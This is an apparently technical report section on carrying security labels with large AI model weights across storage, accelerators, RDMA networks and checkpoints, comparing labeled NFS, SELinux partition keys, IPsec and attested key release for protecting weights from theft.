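Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Developers store them in files and load them into the memory of accelerators, the chips (mostly GPUs) that run the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer, so a company might label a weight file Secret {R&D} and expect every machine in its cluster to enforce the label. None of the works on weight transfer and weight security cited below proposes CIPSO, or any other packet label, for weights, so this section's account of labeling them is an inference from how the separate parts work.

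Large models need many machines at once. *WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) tested weight transfer with Kimi-K2-Instruct, a model with 1.03 trillion parameters that takes up 2.05 terabytes in BF16, which uses two bytes per number. The test ran on 64 computers, or nodes, with eight GPUs each. Half of the nodes trained the model and half ran it.

In such a cluster, one labeled weight file can pass through five hops:

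| Hop | What holds the label | Where the label gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Storage to host | an attribute of the file on the server | a file protocol with no field for labels |
| Host to accelerator | the kernel's record of the loading process | accelerator memory, which has no labels |
| Node to node by RDMA | the kernel's record of the process at each end | the network card, which sends data without the kernel |
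| Trainer to inference servers | the same records, or that of a separate transfer program | conversion of the weights to another layout or number format |
| Checkpoint back to storage | an attribute of the new file | storage or backup software that doesn't accept labels |

### From storage to the accelerator

The file starts on a file server. Version 4.2 of the Network File System (NFS) can carry each file's label, and *Requirements for Labeled NFS* (Haynes, 2014) defines three modes for doing so. In full mode, the server and the client both enforce labels. In limited server mode, the server stores labels and returns them on request, but only the clients enforce them. In guest mode, only one side supports labels, and it has to assign them to the other side's requests or files, for example by network address.

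In full mode, a program on host A would load the weights like this:

1. The program asks to open the file, and A sends the program's label to the server with the request.
2. The server compares that label with the file's. It can also refuse for other reasons, such as a Top Secret request from a subnet cleared only for Secret.
3. The server returns the file and its label.
4. A compares the two labels again under its own policy and lets the program read.

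For later requests A checks first, because it already has the file's label and can avoid sending requests that would fail.

Commercial storage often does less. VAST Data's *NFSv4.2 Security Labels* describes a storage system that supports only limited server mode. NetApp's *Enable NFS v4.2 security labels* describes one that stores and retrieves the labels clients send, but the feature is off by default. The Linux NFS server also leaves labels off unless the administrator sets an option on the exported directory, because clients with different policies could misread one another's labels.

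Haynes warns that limited server mode fails if even one client skips its checks. If an administrator reinstalls one node in a 64-node cluster and forgets to turn SELinux on, users on that node can read every weight file that their ordinary file permissions allow. Haynes suggests defining a label format whose policy requires the server to refuse requests from clients that don't enforce labels.

According to *RTP-LLM* (2026), Alibaba stores its production model checkpoints on an internal cloud file system, which inference nodes mount through FUSE, a Linux interface for file systems that run as ordinary programs. If a file system like this passes no labels to the host, the host has to give every file on it the same label, high enough for the most sensitive model stored there.

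The weights next move from the host to the accelerator. *Breaking the Ice* (2026) compares ways of loading weights in vLLM, a widely used inference program. By default, vLLM maps the file into the host's memory and then copies it to the GPU. Other loaders send the data to the GPU as they read it. In both cases, the kernel compares the program's label with the file's when the program opens the file. Once the weights are in the program's memory or the accelerator's, only the program's label remains. SELinux can control which programs may open the accelerator device, but the device itself handles addresses and numbers, not labels.

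An administrator therefore has to treat all of an accelerator's memory as having the label of the program using it. Something has to clear that memory before a program with a different label gets the device. Labels can also rise at this hop. If a Secret {R&D} program loads public weights, which the rule against reading up permits, the copy in its memory counts as Secret {R&D}.

An inference server may load model weights without opening the weights file. *DeepServe* (2025) describes a method called NPU-fork, in which a new server copies the weights from a running one over direct links between accelerators, which is generally faster than loading them from the host. A label check that happens only when a program opens a file would not apply to the new server.

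### Between nodes by RDMA

Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets a network card read or write another machine's memory without that machine's operating system handling each packet. A program first asks the operating system to set up the card and the memory it may use, then gives its transfers directly to the card (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *fabric-lib*). Current cards reach 400 gigabits per second with delays below a microsecond.

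NetLabel reads and writes CIPSO options in the kernel's IP code, which RDMA transfers bypass. A native InfiniBand packet has no IPv4 header to hold the option. Some RDMA networks run over IP, but the network card builds the header, so NetLabel can't add the option. Without some other check, a Secret program could write weights into the memory of an Unclassified program on another node, and neither kernel would compare the labels.

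The receiving program may not detect the transfer either. In a one-sided write, the sender needs only a connection, an address in the other machine's memory and a key for that memory region. Licker and colleagues use these writes to update inference servers and report that "the inference nodes remain unaware of the transfer". A receiver that must check a label before accepting data can't do so if it doesn't detect the data arriving.

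One of the write operations in *fabric-lib* also delivers a 32-bit number to the receiver. A TSIX token is the same size, so a design modeled on SAMP could in principle send a label's token with every write. But *fabric-lib* already uses the number to count finished transfers, and the sending program chooses its value, so a malicious program could attach any label. To prevent this, a trusted component would have to set the number, adding the kind of step that RDMA was designed to remove.

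That step might still add little delay. Licker and colleagues recorded 1,144 RDMA requests from one training GPU over 1,233 milliseconds during one update of a trillion-parameter model. A check that took 10 microseconds per request would add about 11 milliseconds, or less than 1%. A single request can cover many megabytes of weights, so checking each request takes less work than involving the kernel in every packet, which RDMA's designers were right to avoid.

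### From trainers to inference servers

Weights move most often during reinforcement learning. Inference servers generate answers, trainers adjust the weights according to how good the answers were, and the new weights go back to the servers. This can happen after every training step. Recent systems report these times for one update:

| System | Data | Time |
|---|---|---|
| *LlamaRL* (2025) | several terabytes of weights | about 2 seconds |
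| *fabric-lib* | a trillion-parameter model, from 256 GPUs to 128 | 1.2 to 1.3 seconds |
| *FlashNext-RL* (2026) | about 260 gigabytes, to six inference engines | 15 to 18 seconds |

Jiang and colleagues give a formula for the shortest possible time. Either the trainers' total sending speed sets the limit or the speed at which each inference node can receive its part does:

shortest time = max(model size / trainers' total bandwidth, data per inference node / that node's bandwidth)

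In the largest test, each group of four inference nodes needed a full copy of the 2.05-terabyte model. Each node therefore had to receive at least a quarter of it, about 0.51 terabytes, over links with a nominal speed of 400 gigabytes per second. At that speed, the transfer would take about 1.3 seconds. The system took 2.12 times as long, or roughly 2.7 seconds.

In *FlashNext-RL*, sending the data took about 0.7 seconds per receiving node, and most of the remaining time went on gathering, converting and loading the weights. Because the network was not the bottleneck, a label check once per update, or even once per layer, would hardly be noticeable.

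Converting the weights is a bigger problem for labels than the speed. Trainers and inference servers arrange the same weights differently. According to Jiang and colleagues, one side may split, copy, reorder, pack, transpose or compress them where the other does not. Licker and colleagues convert the weights from two bytes per number to one before sending them. The bytes that arrive therefore don't match the original file, and a digital signature that binds the label Secret {R&D} to that file can't verify them. A trusted converter would have to check the old signature, change the format and sign the result.

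Other programs may also hold the weights in transit. In *RLBoost* (2025), each training node copies the full model into a memory buffer owned by a separate transfer agent, and inference servers fetch the weights from the agent when ready. The agent needs a label that dominates the weights' label, because an unlabeled agent would undo the checks on the training program. It also has to check every server that requests the weights.

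The parts of a model can also arrive by different routes. In *FlashNext-RL*, each inference engine keeps its own copy of one 95 GiB table, so that table is never sent. If the table and the updated weights have different labels, the engine has to run at a label that dominates both.

### Back to storage

A trainer regularly saves its state as a checkpoint so that it can resume after a failure. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) reports an 18 GiB checkpoint for Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about three billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would take about a third of that, so most of the checkpoint must be other training state. The weights and the other state come from the same program and need the same label.

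With labeled NFS, the trainer's host works out a label for the new file and sends it with the request to create the file. The server may refuse but should not choose a different label. Haynes also requires the server to attach the label before any other program can see the file. Otherwise, a program could open a checkpoint between its creation and its labeling.

The checkpoint may then be converted again, from one file format to another. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* reports that Pickle is 1.26 to 1.51 times as fast to write as Safetensors for checkpoints of about 1 GiB or more, while Safetensors is faster to read at every size tested. A team might therefore save in Pickle and convert to Safetensors before using the model. This leaves two copies of the weights, and labeling the first is pointless if the second is unlabeled.

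Labels can also make backups fail. NDMP is a common protocol for backing up file servers, but on NetApp's system an NDMP backup fails when it reaches a labeled file. Administrators then need another backup method, because removing the labels to get the backup to run would leave a full set of unlabeled weights on the backup system.

### What a label in every packet would cost

A cluster could avoid RDMA and send the weights over TCP, where NetLabel works. Take 1 terabyte of weights, about the size of a trillion-parameter model at one byte per number, and packets of 1,500 octets. The IP and TCP headers take 20 octets each, which leaves 1,460 for data. The 20-octet fixed form of the CIPSO option reduces this to 1,440:

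```
without a label:  10^12 / 1,460 = 684.9 million packets
with a label:     10^12 / 1,440 = 694.4 million packets
```

The label adds 9.5 million packets, or about 1.4%, and about 14 gigabytes of traffic, counting all the IP and TCP headers. Over one 400-gigabit link, the transfer would take about 20.8 seconds instead of 20.5. A 36-octet bitmap would increase the packet count by 2.5%. With the 9,000-octet packets that many data centers use, the 20-octet option would increase it by only about 0.2%.

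The extra traffic is minor, but handling the option may be a major problem, because a full 400-gigabit link carries about 33 million packets of 1,500 octets every second. If a router sent packets with options to its general-purpose processor, that processor could not keep up. Any labeled cluster would need switches that forward packets with options at full speed.

Giving up RDMA could also slow jobs considerably. Jiang and colleagues observed GPUs waiting on weight transfer for up to 27% of one production job's running time. If a switch to TCP doubled the transfer time, a job like that would take up to 27% longer.

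The 694 million labels would also all be the same. StJohns and colleagues wanted labels in each packet partly because distributed file systems mix data with different labels in one session. A weight transfer normally has one label throughout, so the two ends can agree on it when they connect. A label in each packet would help only if routers inside the cluster had to enforce it.

### Partition keys under SELinux

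Linux already has a way to check labels when an RDMA connection opens. InfiniBand networks can be divided into partitions, and each packet has a 16-bit partition key that identifies its partition. Jurgens (2017), in *SELinux support for Infiniband RDMA*, gave these keys SELinux labels. The check works like this:

1. A central program, the subnet manager, assigns each network port the partitions it may use.
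2. The administrator gives each partition key, or range of keys, a label in the SELinux policy.
3. A program that wants to use RDMA asks the kernel to set up a pair of queues, one for sending and one for receiving, and names a port and a partition key.
4. SELinux checks whether the program's label permits access to that key. If it doesn't, the kernel refuses to set up the queues.
5. The card then sends and accepts only packets with that key on those queues, without involving the kernel.

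The policy language lets a key's label include a level and categories. An example in *Infiniband Statements* gives keys 0 to 16 on one subnet a range up to level s3 with two categories. A site could reserve one key for Secret {R&D} and let only programs with that label use it. If the training program and the inference server both pass this check, the weights can move between them at full speed.

Permissions can change while a connection is open, so the kernel keeps a list of which queues use which key and rechecks them when the policy or the partition table changes. According to slides from the OpenFabrics Alliance (2016), a queue pair that loses its permission goes into an error state and can no longer transfer data. According to the same slides, users keep their network's normal performance because the check happens only during setup.

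A partition key is a number and provides no cryptographic protection. Anyone who controls a network card or the subnet manager can get around it, so Jurgens added a separate permission for programs that manage the subnet. There can also be at most 32,768 partitions, because one of the key's 16 bits marks the type of membership and the other 15 identify the partition. Four levels and 13 categories already make that many labels (4 × 2^13). A site with more categories could not give every label its own partition and would have to choose the combinations it needs.

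SELinux's reference policy labels only the default partition key that every InfiniBand network has, according to the change that added InfiniBand to the policy, which Red Hat reproduces. Each site must label any other keys it uses. Partition keys are specific to InfiniBand, and many of the transfers above ran on Amazon's Elastic Fabric Adapter, which uses a different protocol. A cluster using that adapter would need another way to separate its traffic.

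### Requirements for a labeled cluster

These hops suggest six requirements:

1. **A shared domain of interpretation.** Every node and file server must use the same table of levels and categories. This is easier for one company than for a military alliance, but rented machines in another company's cloud need the table too.
2. **Labels on stored files.** This includes checkpoints that existed before the system had labels, and somebody has to decide what those labels should be.
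3. **A label bound to each transfer.** The two ends can agree on it when they connect, but a trusted component has to set it, and it has to survive conversion of the weights.
4. **Enforcement at both ends.** The sender must not write to a program with a lower label, and the receiver must not accept weights that its program may not read.
5. **Rules for derived data.** Shards, compressed copies, fine-tuned models and the model's answers all need labels.
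6. **A controlled way to lower a label.** Without one, nobody outside the project could ever use the model.

The fourth requirement depends on each program having the right label when it starts. On a cluster, a scheduler starts programs on many nodes for each user. SchedMD's *SELinux* describes an early version of label support in Slurm, a widely used scheduler. Slurm sends the user's SELinux label with the job, but users can change it. The authentication service that Slurm relies on has no field for the label, so Slurm cannot send it securely, and each site has to write its own scripts to check it. A mistake in those scripts can let a user start a job with a label that permits access to the weights, and every later check will then succeed.

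Sensitivity labels also do not prevent all tampering, which matters more for weights than for most documents. Bell and LaPadula's rules allow a program to write to a higher label. An Unclassified program could therefore replace a Secret model's weights with sabotaged ones without breaking either rule. Requiring equal labels at both ends prevents this between projects with different labels, but programs at the same label can still damage each other's weights.

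### Shards, compressed copies and fine-tuned models

A shard is the part of a model that one GPU or node holds. It should have the same label as the whole model, even though a single shard is of little use. If shards had a lower label, a program at that label could collect them and reassemble the model.

Compressed copies should keep the label as well. A model converted from two bytes per number to one is half the size but keeps most of its abilities. An attacker would probably prefer the smaller copy, since it is quicker to steal and cheaper to run.

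For a fine-tuned model, which starts from existing weights and trains further on new data, the result has to dominate the labels of everything that went into it:

label of result = (highest level of any input, all categories of all inputs)

Suppose a team takes weights labeled Secret {R&D} and trains them on Confidential {FINANCE} documents. The new weights are Secret {FINANCE, R&D}. The model may have memorized parts of the finance documents, so an engineer without access to FINANCE should not use it. If the team saves only the changes to the weights in a separate file, that file gets the same label, because the original weights and the documents both influenced the changes.

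This rule is safe, but it never lowers a label. A team that trains a model on data from one department after another will end up with a model labeled with every department's category, and very few people will have access to all of them. The team could keep separate fine-tuned versions for each department, or ask someone to review the training data and approve a lower label.

### Outputs and lowering a label

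A strict system would also give every answer from a Secret {R&D} model the label Secret {R&D}, because the program that writes the answer has read the weights and the operating system can't check whether the answer contains any of them. Customers without clearance could then never read a reply. Manual review, the usual way to lower a label, is impossible for a service with millions of users.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for AI companies that need to withstand attacks by the most capable governments. It treats outputs as sensitive too, because a competitor could use them to train an imitation of the model. It relies mainly on the weights being much larger than the answers. Hardware limits the rate at which data can leave the protected area, so that copying the weights out would take too long to be practical even if nobody noticed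 the attempt.

The draft leaves the limit to each organization. At 100 kilobytes per second, sending out the 2.05-terabyte model would take about 237 days. Sending a copy compressed to half a byte per weight would take about 60 days. Organizations therefore have to base the limit on the smallest useful copy of the model, not the size of the file on disk. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs the company needs to send. They suggest reducing those outputs, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer.

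The rate limiter is part of a trusted program that lowers the label on answers from Secret {R&D} to one customers can read. The limiter protects the weights because they are large, but it doesn't examine what an answer means, so it can't stop someone from sending out a short secret such as a password or a research idea.

Lowering the label on the weights themselves, for example to publish a model, should be much rarer and require more people. The draft requires two authorized people for privileged operations on protected models. For operations on weights, at least one of them must have the highest of the draft's five clearance levels. Relabeling would naturally belong among these operations, though the draft doesn't list it.

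### The enclave as a single label

Thiergart and colleagues don't require sensitivity labels on packets or files. The NIST text they reproduce mentions trustworthy ways to reassign labels, but their own rule for information flow is about screening data from outside. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, and they expect many other controls to be necessary. The lack of a labeling requirement is therefore weak evidence that they considered labels and rejected them.

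The main protection is the Weight Enclave, an isolated network that contains the weights and the systems that need direct access to them. Each enclave must be in one building. Enclaves may not connect to each other directly, and transfers too large for the rate limit must travel on encrypted physical media. Only approved and signed code may run inside an enclave.

An enclave works much like a system-high network. Everything in it effectively has one label, which its location supplies. If a company has one protected model and the same people may use all of it, explicit labels inside the enclave would add work for little benefit. Labels would be more useful if several teams kept models in the same enclave and some people had access to only one of the models. The company could instead build a separate enclave for each team, but then each team would need its own expensive accelerators, and some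 would sit idle.

The draft standard also requires less trust in the host computer than labeled networking does. An attacker who controls the host's kernel also controls its labels, so labels that only the kernel enforces would not stop the attackers the standard is meant to defend against. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to protect the weights even when the kernel is compromised. In their design, the accelerator controls whether the host can read its memory, data stays encrypted until it reaches the accelerator, and accelerators authenticate each other before exchanging anything.

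Current hardware doesn't fully meet these requirements. According to the draft, memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators still depends on a protected environment in the host's main processor, and manufacturers exclude physical attacks from what they promise to resist. An attacker might also leak data by combining approved operations, even if each is harmless alone.

### Labeled clusters in use

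Labeled clusters exist for scientific and government computing. *Data Centric Multi-Level Security (DC-MLS®) Enterprise Overview* (Swartz, 2025) describes a Lockheed Martin system that sets up clusters with SELinux's multilevel policy. Users connect through a separate network for each security level but share the cluster and its storage. The storage can use NFS or Lustre, a file system for large clusters. The central log server runs at system high because it receives records from every level.

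According to Swartz, only one company's network storage and one scheduler, Altair's PBS Pro, had been certified for the system, and most projects that need multilevel security don't have staff with the expertise to build it themselves. Penguin Solutions' *Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux)*, a manual for other cluster software, says that configuring a whole cluster for multilevel security "requires significant effort".

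The Lockheed Martin system runs IP over InfiniBand, which makes the InfiniBand card behave like an ordinary network interface. This traffic goes through the kernel's IP code, so CIPSO could label it, although Swartz doesn't mention CIPSO. Traffic from programs that use the card directly still wouldn't carry CIPSO labels.

A project at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is closer to what an AI company might need. In the poster *SETOSS*, Whitehurst, D'Hooge and Foraker tested sharing one cluster among projects instead of giving each project its own. They used SELinux with categories but no hierarchy of levels. Each user could access one category at a time, the InfiniBand network was partitioned to match the categories, and a firewall separated the jobs. The file servers were reachable only from inside the cluster. *SETOSS* concludes that the approach is feasible but gives no performance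 figures.

Earlier work suggests that performance need not be a serious obstacle. *Improving Mandatory Access Control for HPC clusters* describes using SELinux categories on a cluster open to many users, including access control on fast network file systems, and reports an acceptable effect on speed. insideHPC's *ClusterStor solution for HPC and big data* (2015) describes a Seagate storage product that combined SELinux with Lustre for multilevel clusters. These systems handled scientific and government data. Moving a trillion-parameter model every few seconds is a different load, so its performance would need to be tested separately.

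### Comparing the designs

| Design | What it enforces | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One label per node or partition | data enters or leaves a group of machines only through a checked gateway | everything inside has the same label |
| Partition keys under SELinux | which programs may open RDMA connections in which partition | what they send afterward, and forged packets |
| NFSv4.2 file labels | which programs may open which weight files | copies in memory, and clients that skip their checks |
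| Labeled IPsec | which programs may exchange traffic at a given label, with encryption | RDMA traffic, unless the network card does the encryption |
| Keys released only to attested nodes | which machines can decrypt which weights | what the approved software does after decryption |

The first design is the simplest and needs no new protocol. It suits a company with one sensitive model or enough machines to give each project its own group. Machines in a group can use RDMA freely because every program on them has the same label.

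If several projects must share machines, file labels and partition keys work well together. File labels control who can load the weights, and partition keys control where a program can send them. Both depend on the program's SELinux label, so the administrator has one policy to maintain. Neither protects the weights from someone who controls the kernel, and both need a scheduler that users can't trick into giving their programs a different label.

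Labeled IPsec is better suited to links between buildings than to links inside a cluster. It protects against people with access to the cable, but each pair of hosts needs its own security associations, one in each direction for each label. Jiang and colleagues' 64 nodes form 2,016 pairs, which would need 4,032 associations for a single label and 32,256 for eight.

Of these designs, only releasing keys to attested nodes can protect weights on untrusted storage and network equipment. The company encrypts each model with a key that stands for the model's label, and a key server gives that key only to machines that prove they are running approved software. File systems that discard labels then matter much less, because they hold only encrypted data. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sketches a related system, in which attested hardware protects both the model and the users' data while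 the model runs.

The key server would still need a list of the labels each machine may have, and the approved software would have to encrypt each new checkpoint with the right key. If a team fine-tunes a Secret {R&D} model on finance documents, the software has to use the key for Secret {FINANCE, R&D}. If it uses the old key, every machine approved for Secret {R&D} can read the new checkpoint.
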